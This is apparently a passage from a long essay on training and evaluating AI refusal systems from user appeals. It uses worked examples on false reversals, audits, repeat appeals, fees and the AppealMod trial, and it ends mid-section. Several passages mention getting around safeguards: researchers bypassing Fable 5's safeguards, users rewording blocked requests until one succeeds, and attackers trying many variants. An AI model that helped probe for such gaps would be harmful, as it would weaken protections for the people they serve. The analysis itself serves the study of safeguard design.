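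D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that, in both examples, the data for evaluating a decision system were collected under that same system. Appeals have this problem twice over, because a request gets a label only if the system refuses it and the user then chooses to appeal. That choice may also depend on whether the user's purpose was innocent, which the developer can't see.

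### One-sided feedback

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that finds out whether it was right only when it accepts an item. The name comes from an imaginary packing plant where a worker judges apples by their looks. The worker can find out whether an apple was good by tasting it, but learns nothing from the ones thrown away. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives spam filtering as a practical example. People notice spam that reaches their inbox, but they may never see a genuine message that the filter hid.

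An AI system that learns from appeals may get feedback when it wrongly refuses a request, but it gets almost none when it answers one it should have refused, because users who got help won't appeal. Liu and colleagues saw in the chat logs that some of these users even say thank you.

The theory offers some hope. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner succeeds if its regret, meaning its mistakes beyond those of the best available rule, grows more slowly than the number of apples. To succeed, the learner has to taste some apples it expects to be bad. Outside some degenerate tasks, all the known methods used randomness until *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) presented a widely applicable one that didn't.

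These results assume that tasting an apple always reveals whether it is good. But a refusal often leaves the developer without feedback, because most refused users don't appeal. Unlike the apple sorter, though, the developer can ask a reviewer whether the answer in a stored conversation was right, without refusing anybody.

### Posts left online

Social media companies also hear from people who think they removed too little. Of the 12,400 eligible disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received in the year to March 2026, 39% came from people who wanted a platform to take down somebody else's post. The centre reviewed the content in about 2,100 of these disputes and decided against the platform in 63% of them, compared with 52% for posts the platform had removed. A platform that trained a model on both sets of decisions would have examples of removing too little as well as removing too much.

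These complaints are selective too. Three civil society organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, filed about half of the reviewed disputes over posts left online, and won 68% of them. They work on hate speech, which accounts for 1,433 of the reviewed cases. Only 19 concerned restricted goods and services, and the platforms won them all. The cases therefore provide some information about the moderation of hate speech in Slovak or Polish, but very little about that of drug sales.

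Requests to remove a post also vary with who is reading it. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how different groups judged identical comments. The predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants, and women asked for removal more often than men. Women and Asian participants asked for more removals even though they didn't perceive the comments as more toxic.

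Biased complaints about posts left online are still better than none, and private chats produce almost none. If a model helps someone write malware, the victim never sees the conversation and may not know that a model was involved. Outside researchers sometimes report these failures instead, as Amazon's team did when it found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They can show that a technique works, but not how often ordinary users get answers they shouldn't.

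### A million refusals

An invented example shows how much appeals can miss. Suppose a system refuses one million requests in a month, and 50,000 of those refusals are wrongful. Users appeal 10% of the wrongful refusals and 1% of the correct ones. Reviewers reverse 90% of the wrongful refusals they see and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrongful refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
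|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |
| Reversed | 4,500 | 475 | 4,975 |
| Appealed but upheld | 500 | 9,025 | 9,525 |
| Never appealed | 45,000 | 940,500 | 985,500 |

The false reversal rate is 475/4,975, or about 9.5%, which is quite good for training data. The problem is that 45,000 wrongful refusals are never appealed, so no reviewer sees them.

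Five percent of refusals are wrong, but the developer could also misread the totals. It could overestimate the error rate because reviewers reversed 34% of appeals, or underestimate it because those reversals came to only 0.5% of all refusals.

The appeal rates in the example are guesses, but they aren't unreasonably high. Users appeal 1.45% of refusals overall, which is below the appeal rate for Anthropic's bans but far above the rate for Google Shopping's automated actions, which is under 0.07%.

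The false reversal rate depends heavily on how many of the system's refusals are wrongful. If only 10,000 of the million refusals were wrongful and everything else stayed the same, reviewers would make 900 true reversals and 495 false ones, a false reversal rate of about 35%. The reviewers would be just as careful as before, but they would have fewer real mistakes to find among a similar number of bad appeals.

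### Training on reversals again and again

Now suppose the developer trains on the reversals every month and on nothing else.

1. Each of the 4,975 reversals becomes an example in which answering was better than refusing.
2. After training, the system answers those requests and others like them, including some that the policy would have it refuse.
3. The users who receive these wrongful answers don't complain, so no example tells the system to go back to refusing.
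4. The next month's appeals concern only the requests that the system still refuses, and the developer trains on those reversals too.

If the training data contains only reversed refusals, answering is preferred to refusing in every comparison. Under the preference formula, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which is infinite when answering has no losses. The simplest way for a model to fit this data is to answer every request.

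How fast the system drifts depends on how many other requests each correction affects. Suppose the same million requests come in every month, and each round of training leads the system to answer 20% of the requests it still wrongly refuses and 2% of those it correctly refuses. These percentages are invented, but they favor the method, because they make the system ten times as likely to start answering a request it wrongly refused as one it correctly refused.

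| Rounds of training | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful answers | Reversals in the next month | False reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 4,975 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 19,000 | 4,066 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 16,384 | 91,275 | 1,904 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 5,369 | 173,781 | 871 | 44.5% |

The first round corrects 10,000 wrongful refusals and creates 19,000 wrongful answers, because correct refusals outnumber wrongful ones by 19 to 1. A round of training reduces the total number of mistakes only if each wrongful refusal is more than 19 times as likely to be reversed as each correct one. If a wrongful answer does more damage than a wrongful refusal, the ratio has to be higher to reduce the total damage.

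Meanwhile, every measure the developer can see is improving. Reversals fall by more than 80% over ten rounds, and appeals fall too. But the training data get worse, because wrongful refusals decline faster than correct ones.

A sensible developer would also train on the appeals that reviewers rejected. Answering would then have 4,975 wins and 9,525 losses in the first month, and the score difference would be about −0.65, in favour of refusing. The correct difference across all refusals would be about −2.9, so the appeals would still make answering look much too attractive. Older examples of harmful requests would slow the drift further. But rejected appeals only cover requests that the system still refuses. Once it starts answering some new kind of harmful request, appeals can't provide examples to correct it.

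### A floor under the number of mistakes

The same reversals are much more useful as a minimum count of mistakes. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue that successful appeals give a valid lower bound on the number of mistakes a platform makes but a poor estimate of the total. They work at Meta, but their paper is purely theoretical, deals with removed posts, and uses no data from any platform.

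Let *D* be the number of removals in a defined group, *R* the number reversed on appeal and *F* the unknown number that were wrong. If each reversal identifies a different wrongful removal, *R* is a lower bound on *F* (*R* ≤ *F*). This bound holds no matter who appeals or why, but if only journalists appeal, or only people with spare time, *R* will be smaller and the bound less informative.

The bound rests on four assumptions about the records:

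- Every reversal belongs to a removal in the group. A company can't compare reversals that arrived in March with removals made in March, because some of the reversals will concern earlier removals.
- The company counts at most one reversal for each removal.
- The reviewer had the same evidence, context and policy as the original system, and applied the same standard.
- A reversal means that the original decision really did break the company's policy.

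The last two will often fail, for the reasons given in the previous section. Agarwal and colleagues therefore write ε for the share of reversals that aren't genuine admissions of error, which is close to the false reversal rate. The bound then becomes *F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*. Reversals by default would also count towards ε.

They illustrate this with a platform that promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. That is 4.7%, so the platform seems to have broken its promise. It could have kept the promise only if at least 17,000 of the reversals were false, which is 1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2% of them. The finding therefore requires only confidence that ε is below 36.2%, not an exact value. The platform can also reach this finding before every appeal is decided, because the count of reversals can only rise. If all the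 reversals are genuine, the promise is broken once the count passes 30,000, about 64% of the final total.

In the example of a million refusals, the corrected lower bound is 4,500, which is valid but only about one-eleventh of the true number of wrongful refusals, 50,000. A developer that had promised an error rate below 3% would therefore pass the test with a true error rate of 5%. Agarwal and colleagues stress that passing is no evidence of quality, and that a company can make passing easier just by granting fewer appeals.

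TikTok's figures for late 2025 appear to fail the test, which is a reason to inspect the records but doesn't yet show that TikTok's moderation is worse than reported. Reversals were above 6% of removals, while the implied error rate was 2.4%, so about 62% of the reversals would have to be false for the two figures to agree. Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most likely cause of such a conflict, and the 2.4% was a measurement rather than a promise made beforehand.

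A similar bound applies to harmful posts left online. If users' reports lead a platform to remove 140,000 posts it had missed, and it removes a million others by itself, the platform caught at most 1,000,000/1,140,000 of the violating posts, or 87.7%, assuming no other part of the company was also removing such posts. Private chats produce hardly any reports, so there is no comparable upper limit on the share of harmful requests the system appears to catch.

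### Users who don't appeal

The lower bound is valid no matter who appeals, but the training data reflect only the people who do. Agarwal and colleagues note that their test gives less protection to groups who appeal less.

Many people don't appeal because they don't know they can. Durani, Koirala and colleagues (2025) collected 299 survey responses over two weeks for *Analysis of User Behaviour and Awareness of Meta's Content Moderation in India*. Of the respondents, 93% knew how to report a post, but more than 60% didn't know they could ask Meta to review its decision on a report. Only 15.1% knew about both that review and the further appeal to the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears challenges to Meta's decisions. The survey is small and mostly concerns reports about other people's posts, so it can't show how many Indians would contest a decision against themselves. But the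 Board suggested in its 2021 annual report that low numbers of appeals from outside Europe, the United States and Canada could mean that users there didn't know about it.

Others know the procedure but don't expect it to work. In the same survey, 64.2% doubted that Meta would act on a report, and half said they hadn't noticed any notification about the status of a report they had filed. Durani and colleagues partly blame the design of the apps. On Instagram, users have to follow a small red dot to find the outcome of a report, which is listed under "Support Request".

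Other barriers are practical. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts in most EU languages, but people have to fill in its forms in one of seven. A Slovak speaker who knows none of the seven can't easily file a dispute, though the Slovak organisation digiQ has filed many about posts in Slovak. The centre received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest between September 2025 and March 2026. This doesn't show that Pinterest makes very few mistakes, since users may not know that dispute bodies exist. The centre has suggested how the company could tell users about them more clearly.

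The only hint about who appeals AI refusals is that the Fable 5 complainants whose names or jobs appeared in the press were mostly scientists and security workers. A hospice nurse whose question about a dose is refused in the middle of a shift is more likely to look it up somewhere else than to appeal. If the developer learns mainly from appeals, the model will improve on epidemiology and software security long before it improves on the nurse's questions.

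### Weighting by the chance of appeal

An easy remedy is to give more weight to appeals from people who rarely appeal. Suppose half of the 50,000 wrongful refusals affect professionals, who appeal 18% of them, and half affect other users, who appeal 2%. The overall rate is still 10%. Of the 4,500 true reversals, 4,050 come from professionals and 450 from other users, although both groups received the same number of wrongful refusals.

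To correct this, the developer weights each case by 1 divided by its chance of being appealed. A professional's reversal then counts as 1/0.18, or about 5.6 cases, and another user's as 1/0.02, or 50, so the two groups carry equal weight in training. Researchers who study learning from incomplete labels call this chance a propensity score. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines it as *e*(*x*), the probability that a positive case (here, a wrongful refusal) with features *x* gets a label, and gives the example of patients whose decision to see a doctor depends on their money and the severity of their symptoms.

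The weights are right only if the developer's estimate of *e*(*x*) is right. If other users actually appeal 1% of wrongful refusals, a weight of 50 is half what it should be. If a group never appeals, it provides no examples to weight. Large weights also magnify mistakes, since one false reversal from the group that appeals less counts as 50. And weighting changes only how much each example counts, so if every reversal favours answering, the weighted data will too.

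A developer can't get *e*(*x*) from appeals alone, because they don't show how many wrongful refusals went unappealed. The developer might try a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed for medical tests. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the proportion of checked patients who have the disease to estimate how many unchecked patients have it, separately for each test result. A developer could do the same for each range of classifier scores.

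That would fail badly in the example. Suppose all million refusals have the same score and reviewers identify every wrongful refusal they see. They would find 5,000 wrongful refusals among the 14,500 appealed, or 34.5%. Applying that rate to the whole million gives an estimate of about 345,000 wrongful refusals, nearly seven times the true number.

The correction fails because it assumes that two refusals with the same score are equally likely to be appealed, whether or not they were wrongful. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains the same condition in medicine: the estimated share of positive results that are correct is unbiased if doctors choose whom to check from the test result alone, but not if they also use other information about the patient. Appellants nearly always have information beyond the score. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers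 with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case is checked is unrelated to the truth, and that every kind of case has some minimum chance of being checked. When whoever decides what gets checked knows more than the records show, the paper derives only a range of possible answers.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything relevant. It proposes adding examples from cases where experts consistently make the same decision. A developer could similarly add requests that reviewers always agree the system should refuse, whether or not anyone has appealed. That would supply some of the missing examples in favour of refusing, as long as the reviewers don't all share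 the same mistake.

### Audit samples

A more reliable remedy is an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random for review whether or not anyone complained. If the developer draws 1,000 of the million refusals and reviews them perfectly, it should find about 50 wrongful ones. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate would typically fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. The developer would learn more about its error rate from this sample than from all 14,500 appeals. Audited cases also have no appellant adding a new explanation, so the reviewer considers only what the system could see.

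Reviewers' mistakes do more damage in an audit than in appeals. With the error rates assumed earlier, reviewers would correctly flag 45 of the 50 wrongful refusals in the sample and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 correct ones. The measured rate of wrongful refusals would be 9.3% instead of 5%, and more than half of the flagged refusals would actually be correct. Appeals contain a much higher proportion of wrongful refusals, so the same reviewers' flags are right more often. A developer that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct the overall estimate, but it should have someone check the flagged cases again before training on them.

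Meta's published figures show how much such measurements depend on reviewers. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks its rules, from samples that reviewers label. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%, which the company attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected labelling. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Because that is a share of hundreds of billions of posts rather than of removals, it could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes in a quarter.

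Agarwal and colleagues show that a company learns little about its system by checking an audit against the count of reversals in the obvious way. Suppose the audit puts an upper limit of 64,000 on wrongful refusals, with 97.5% confidence, and the company sets an alarm to go off if genuine reversals exceed that limit. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful refusals, so the alarm can go off only when the limit is too low, which will happen at most 2.5% of the time however bad the system gets. An alarm would therefore point to a fault in the audit or the records.

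The developer can also use an audit to learn who appeals. If the audit finds 50 wrongful refusals, users will have appealed about five of them, which is enough to show that most users don't appeal but not enough to compare professionals with everyone else. A sample of 20,000 refusals would contain about 1,000 wrongful ones, of which users would have appealed about 100, and the developer could begin to estimate *e*(*x*) for large groups.

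To find wrongful answers, the developer has to audit answers as well as refusals. Auditing answers is much harder because wrongful ones are rare. Suppose the system gives 100 million answers in a month and 10,000 of them are wrongful, or one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none would still be consistent with an error rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 wrongful answers. The statistical corrections from medicine don't solve this problem. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that they perform poorly when there are few missed cases to learn from.

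The developer can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects mistakes. Suppose one million of the answers had classifier scores just below the threshold for refusal, and these include half of the wrongful answers. A sample of 10,000 from this group should contain about 50. Because the developer chose the sampling rate, it knows exactly how much weight to give each case, which it never knows with appeals. The other 5,000 wrongful answers are scattered among 99 million conversations with lower scores, and reviewers would have to read about a million of those to find 50.

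## Persistent appellants and the cost of appealing

The example of a million refusals assumed that each user appeals once. But a user who loses may be able to appeal again, and if reviewers make mistakes, appealing again is sometimes enough to win.

Persistence here means repeating an appeal without adding anything that bears on the decision. The hospice nurse is persisting if a reviewer turns her down and she writes again the next day in stronger terms, but if she sends proof of her registration, the reviewer has new evidence and a reason to look again. Pointing to a line in the policy that the reviewer overlooked falls in between, because it adds no fact about her request but could expose a mistake.

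Persistence isn't a sign of dishonesty. In the example, reviewers wrongly reject 500 appeals against mistaken refusals, and those users have the most reason to appeal again. But the company can't tell them apart from the thousands of users who were correctly refused.

There is almost no published evidence on repeated appeals against AI refusals. The best experiment is on bans from a Reddit community, and the largest counts are of complaints to Google's services. Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests does apply to refusals, but it is a charge for asking the model, not for appealing.

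### Five attempts at the same appeal

Suppose every appellant in the example keeps appealing until they win or have appealed five times, and a different reviewer judges each appeal independently. Reviewers mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct refusals they see, so the chance that a given correct refusal is reversed within five appeals is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

| Attempt that succeeds | True reversals | False reversals | Share false |
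|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,500 | 475 | 9.5% |
| Second | 450 | 451 | 50% |
| Third | 45 | 429 | 91% |
| Fourth | 5 | 407 | 99% |
| Fifth | fewer than 1 | 387 | 99.9% |
| All | 5,000 | 2,149 | 30% |

The false reversal rate rises from about 9.5% to about 30%. The second attempt leads to 450 good appeals being granted but also adds 451 false reversals, which might be a fair trade if rejecting a good appeal and granting a bad one did equal damage. From the third attempt on, nearly all successful appeals should have been rejected.

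Reviewers also have to make about 48,500 decisions instead of 14,500, and 89% of those concern correct refusals.

Most people won't try five times, but the few who do can cause a disproportionate share of the false reversals. If one appellant in ten tries five times and the rest stop after one attempt, the false reversal rate is only about 12%, but that tenth accounts for a third of the false reversals.

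The stopping rule is more of a problem than the extra reviewing, because the process can end early only when the appellant wins. If the company instead gave each appeal to three independent reviewers and followed the majority, it would reverse 97% of the wrongful refusals and 0.7% of the correct ones, for a false reversal rate of about 1.4%. This would take at most 43,500 decisions, fewer than the five attempts require.

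### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These figures depend on reviewers erring independently, but reviewers who share guidelines and training will often make the same mistakes. If they all reached the same decision on every request, the false reversal rate would stay at 9.5% however many times people appealed, and the 500 wrongly rejected appellants would lose every time.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose a tenth of the correct refusals under appeal are borderline, meaning each reviewer has a 50% chance of reversing them, and reviewers never reverse the others. Reviewers still reverse 5% of correct refusals on a single review, but over five attempts they reverse 9.7%, not 23%. If a fifth of the wrongful refusals are borderline in the same way, and reviewers always reverse the rest, the false reversal rate after five attempts is about 16%.

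That is a lower rate, but the errors may do more harm in training. They are concentrated at the edge of the policy, rather than scattered across all kinds of requests as independent errors are, so training on them teaches the model to allow requests just past that edge. The panel of three also stops helping, because it still reverses half of the borderline refusals and the false reversal rate is back at 9.5%.

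A company can find out which situation it is in by having two people separately review refusals it already knows were correct. If their errors are independent, they will both reverse the same refusal about 0.25% of the time. In the borderline case, they will do so 2.5% of the time.

If an automated reviewer always gives the same decision on the same text, repeating an appeal won't change the result, but an appellant can keep changing the wording until one version succeeds. Users can already do this with the original request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advises people whose request is blocked on both Fable 5 and the weaker model to edit the message and retry. This is sensible advice for someone whose harmless question was blocked because of a single word, but someone looking for a gap in the safeguards would do the same thing.

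### Rules that remove the advantage

The simplest rule is to decide each underlying request only once. Google Maps and Google Play accept no repeat complaints, according to Google's *EU DSA Report* (2025). This rule makes mistaken rejections permanent, so it works best when the decision is made carefully, for example by a majority of a panel. If the company wants to offer a second review, it can give one automatically to every rejected appeal, so that persistent users gain no advantage.

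A limit on repeat appeals needs a way to recognise the same request in different words. The company can first check whether requests come from the same account and conversation, then compare their meaning. If it groups too few requests together, users can appeal again by paraphrasing, but if it groups too many, an old rejection blocks a new question. "What dose of this drug is fatal?" and "What is the highest safe dose?" are closely related, but the policy might well treat them differently. The comparison should cover what the system could see when it refused and leave out the arguments made on appeal, because a better argument doesn't change the request.

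Different users also send the same request. If 500 people appeal the block on "What is protein?", the company can merge them into one case for training and still keep the count, which helps it decide what to fix first. (A count that one group has inflated with many accounts is a separate problem.)

After a decision, the company should reopen a case at an appellant's request only for new evidence that could change the outcome under the policy. If any new detail were enough, appellants would learn to attach an irrelevant one each time. Somebody has to judge what is new, but that check is quicker than a full review if the record lists what the last reviewer saw. The company may also reopen cases itself, for instance when an audit shows that a reviewer misunderstood a rule.

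The last rule is that each case should produce one training label, however often the user appealed, and that label shouldn't simply be the latest decision. If four reviewers reject an appeal and a fifth grants it on the same facts, a database that overwrites the old outcome records a reversal. The table shows that such a reversal is almost certainly false if reviewers err independently. Keeping all five decisions as separate examples is also wrong, because it gives the persistent user's request five times the weight of anyone else's. A request that won on new evidence gets its own label, as in the nurse's case.

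### What a price on appeals can do

These rules limit how often people appeal, and charging for appeals can also affect who appeals. Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals let a legal system use what litigants know about mistaken decisions. If appeals come mostly from people who suffered an error, the higher court can correct errors by rehearing a small subset of cases, which may be cheaper than making every trial more accurate.

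The condition for this sorting is short. In Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), *R*c is the expected return from an appeal if the first decision was wrong, *R*n is the return if it was right, *c* is the private cost of appealing and *f* is a fee. Only people with good cases appeal when

*R*c > *c* + *f* > *R*n.

The court can add a fee if appealing is so cheap that everyone does it, or pay a subsidy if it is so expensive that even people with good cases don't appeal.

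Suppose a reversal is worth $10 to every user in the example. An appeal is then worth $9 to a user who was wrongly refused, who wins 90% of the time, and 50 cents to one who was correctly refused, who wins 5% of the time. Any total cost between those amounts would deter the second group but not the first. Charging that much for each attempt would also deter users from repeating a bad appeal, since every further attempt is worth the same 50 cents. If a single payment covered five independent attempts, a bad appeal would be worth $2.26, and the total cost would have to exceed that to deter it.

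Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that judges would notice if only people with good cases appealed. A rational judge could then reverse every decision without reading the file, so people with bad cases would start to appeal too, and appeals would no longer separate good cases from bad. Shavell answered that judges should decide on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. He reported that the teachers of civil procedure he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite that fact.

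A company can go further than a court by hiding from its reviewers whether the appellant paid. But if it trains an automated reviewer on past decisions, and most paid appeals succeeded, the reviewer may learn to favour appellants in general. Schwartz's objection would then apply even though nobody had reasoned that way.

The bigger difficulty with AI refusals is that some users value a reversal much more than others. Suppose an answer is worth $5 to an honest student and $500 to someone planning a crime. If the student's appeal has a 90% chance of succeeding and the criminal's has a 5% chance, the appeals are worth $4.50 and $25. Any fee high enough to deter the criminal would also deter the student. Users also know their own purposes much better than they know the policy, so an honest person may not know whether the refusal was an error.

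A refundable deposit works better than a fee because it charges people with bad appeals more on average. Schwartz thought this was impossible, since the court can't identify them in advance. If the company returns the deposit to anyone who wins, an appellant who was wrongly refused loses it 10% of the time and one who was correctly refused loses it 95% of the time. With a $30 deposit, the student expects to gain $1.50 by appealing and the criminal expects to lose $3.50. The student still has to risk $30 for an answer worth $5, and many students would sensibly decline.

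### The AppealMod trial

An appeals process can also require effort from the user. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in a randomised trial with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a photo-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million members. The moderators had complained that a user could appeal a ban with one sentence, while moderators then had to investigate the user's history and ask follow-up questions.

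The trial ran for four months, from April to August 2022. Half of the 880 users who appealed permanent bans followed the usual process, in which their messages went straight to the moderators. A bot sent the others a link to a form. The form asked them to describe what they had done and why, explain how they might act differently, restate the rule they had broken in their own words, and pick out which of five comments the community would allow. Moderators saw these appeals only after the user had completed the form.

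| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

About 70% of the users sent to the form dropped out, although those who finished it typically took less than five minutes. Moderators saw only 30% of appeals but granted roughly as many as in the control group. They also answered 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% in the control group.

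The users who dropped out differed from those who finished. Atreja and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether the appeal would succeed. A ten-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of success was associated with 40% higher odds of completing the form. Of the users whose first message was toxic, 9% finished, compared with 33% of the rest.

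This is good evidence that asking appellants for a little effort can save reviewers a lot of work. The evidence that it doesn't harm honest users is weaker. The difference between 48 and 42 grants was not statistically significant, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 5.5 percentage points lower with the form to 2.5 points higher. Since the success rate in the control group was 11%, the trial can't rule out that the form prevented nearly half of the appeals that would have succeeded. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the users who gave up were insincere or toxic, but about 260 of the 311 had written nothing that the toxicity filter flagged. The study collected no demographic information, and the researchers acknowledge that the English-only form may have been harder for people whose first language isn't English.

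A granted appeal on r/pics also meant something different from a reversal under a refusal policy. The moderators looked for regret and an understanding of the rules, and they were less willing to unban people who denied doing anything wrong. The form therefore selected users the moderators were inclined to forgive, which may exclude some users they had banned by mistake. A form for appealing refusals would need questions about what the user was trying to do and why the policy allows it. The second is hard to answer if the company hasn't explained the refusal. Even in the r/pics pilot, 11 of the 34 people who finished the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the notice had given a reason.

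Filling in the form also takes much less work than it did in 2022. The trial ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone appealing against an AI refusal already has access to a model that can write a thoughtful answer in seconds. One moderator had warned the researchers that the questions lose their value once people work out the expected answers.

### Suspensions under Article 23

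The Digital Services Act instead penalizes people only for repeated unfounded complaints. Article 23 requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The same rule covers unfounded notices, which are reports about other people's content.

Google's figures for the first half of 2025 and Kieran Maynard's compilation for the second half show how unevenly platforms use it.

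| Service | Period | Reported under Article 23 for unfounded complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | January to June 2025 | 40,355 users suspended |
| Ads on YouTube | January to June 2025 | 114,362 appeals suspended |
| Ads on Google Shopping, Maps and Play | January to June 2025 | 19,607 appeals suspended |
| YouTube | January to June 2025 | None, because it did not restrict complaints |
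| YouTube | July to December 2025 | 1,516,915 suspensions |
| All other very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 137,389 suspensions |

YouTube's share of suspensions rose from zero to 92% within half a year. It may have changed its policy, but the EU's standard reporting template also took effect on 1 July 2025, and the later figure may include advertising. That figure amounts to one suspension for every 4.6 complaints, so it is more plausibly a count of complaints that YouTube declined to process than a count of people. Outsiders can't tell from these numbers how many people lost the right to complain.

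They can't tell whether platforms apply the rule well, either. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on the content moderation duties, with Article 23 among the worst.

The rule would do little to reduce the chance that one of five appeals succeeds by mistake. A manifestly unfounded complaint is one that a layperson can see is hopeless, and reviewers rarely grant those by mistake. The false reversals come from appeals that look plausible, which a user could repeat without being suspended. Suspending users for the number of appeals they lose would catch more persistent appellants, but also honest specialists. For example, a toxicologist's questions might all fall inside a deliberate safety margin. Refusing them is correct under the policy, so she would lose five appeals in a row 77% of the time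 in the example with independent outcomes, and a company that suspends people after five losses would usually suspend her. Google closes a suspended user's complaints without assessing them, so she would lose any good ones too.

### Anthropic's charge for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output. These are requests blocked by its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier language model development. Blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity, are free if they come before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", and that it applies to the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

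The charge grows with the number of attempts, as a fee for each appeal would. Someone who needs 1,000 variants of a request to find one that gets through now pays for the 999 failures, while an ordinary user with one blocked question pays for one. Anthropic hasn't published data on whether attacks have fallen, and a well-funded attacker may consider the charge small.

Choosing the categories with the fewest false positives makes sense because fewer honest people pay. But users are charged whether or not the block was right, and Anthropic's page mentions no refund for people who report a mistake. A user can even be charged for a block caused by a connected file that somebody else wrote. An automatic refund after a successful appeal would make the charge similar to the refundable deposit, but it would also give people a financial reason to appeal.

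### Honest people who can't pay

Any burden that discourages bad appeals also discourages some good ones, and appealing is already hard. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users by Sarah Myers West in which 245 had chosen not to appeal, some for much the same reasons as Meta's users in India. The 230 who did appeal ran into difficulties, such as being told they could appeal but not how.

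The loss also distorts the training data. In the earlier version of the example, professionals supplied 90% of the true reversals and other users 10%. Suppose a new form halves the professionals' appeals and cuts both other users' appeals and bad appeals by 90%. The false reversal rate improves from 9.5% to about 2%, but true reversals fall from 4,500 to 2,070, and only 45 of those come from other users. The nurse, who has a few minutes between patients, would probably be among those who stop appealing.

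One reply is that honest people will make the effort to appeal because they have more to gain. That was roughly true on r/pics, where users wanted to rejoin a community. It is less convincing for a single refused answer, which the user can often find elsewhere faster than they can fill in a form.

Another option is to help the people who find it hardest to appeal, by waiving fees or accepting appeals in any language. Letting users draft their appeals with a model would help those who struggle with written English. But it would also make bad appeals easier to write, so the company couldn't rely on the effort of writing to deter anyone.

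Charging only for repeat appeals is a better answer. If the first appeal is free, 4,500 of the 5,000 people with good appeals in the example win without paying. The other 500, whom a reviewer wrongly rejected, would have to pay to appeal again. If reviewers' errors are independent, an automatic second review would also correct most of those 500 rejections.

The company can also do the sorting itself. Shavell (2010) analysed discretionary review, in which a court looks briefly at a case before deciding whether to hear it in full. An AI company could likewise give every appeal a short preliminary reading and send only the promising ones to a full review. Users would have no extra work, but a hurried first reader may dismiss badly written appeals, which often come from the same people a form or a fee would have deterred. To find out how often the first reader makes this mistake, the company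 would have to give a random share of the dismissed appeals a full review.

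## Persuasion, new evidence and proof of identity

A hurried reader who dismisses clumsy appeals will probably also grant eloquent ones. To see how much eloquence should count, suppose the hospice nurse argues in her appeal that the company's policy already allows questions about the safety of common medicines, gives her nursing registration number, and explains that a patient's relatives may have been doubling the tablets.

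A reviewer can test the argument against the policy without believing anything about her. If she is right, the refusal was wrongful no matter who sent the question, and the developer can correct it for everyone. The registration number is a checkable fact, since the company can look it up and confirm that the account belongs to the same person. The story about the relatives may well be true, but the company has no way to check it.

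Some checkable facts in an appeal are true whoever sends the request, while others are only about the user who appealed. Suppose a user appeals a refusal to give a drug's fatal dose. If she points out that any clinical reference book lists it, the reviewer can check one, and the fact is true whoever asks. Her professional registration can also be checked, but it isn't evidence about other people who ask the same question. Before training on anything in an appeal, a developer can ask whether it would still be true if someone else had sent the same request.

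Good writing makes a claim easier to believe, even though the reviewer has no way to check it. It can't change a registration number, and it shouldn't change how the reviewer reads a written rule.

The access programmes are the only evidence below that directly concerns refusals. The experiments on pressure mostly use factual questions and puzzles, and the main experiment on training uses simulated users.

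### Honest appellants and a correct refusal

Even if every word of the nurse's appeal is true, the refusal may still have been correct, because the system had only one short question, and someone planning to poison a relative could have sent the same one. It had to either answer everyone who sends that question or refuse them all.

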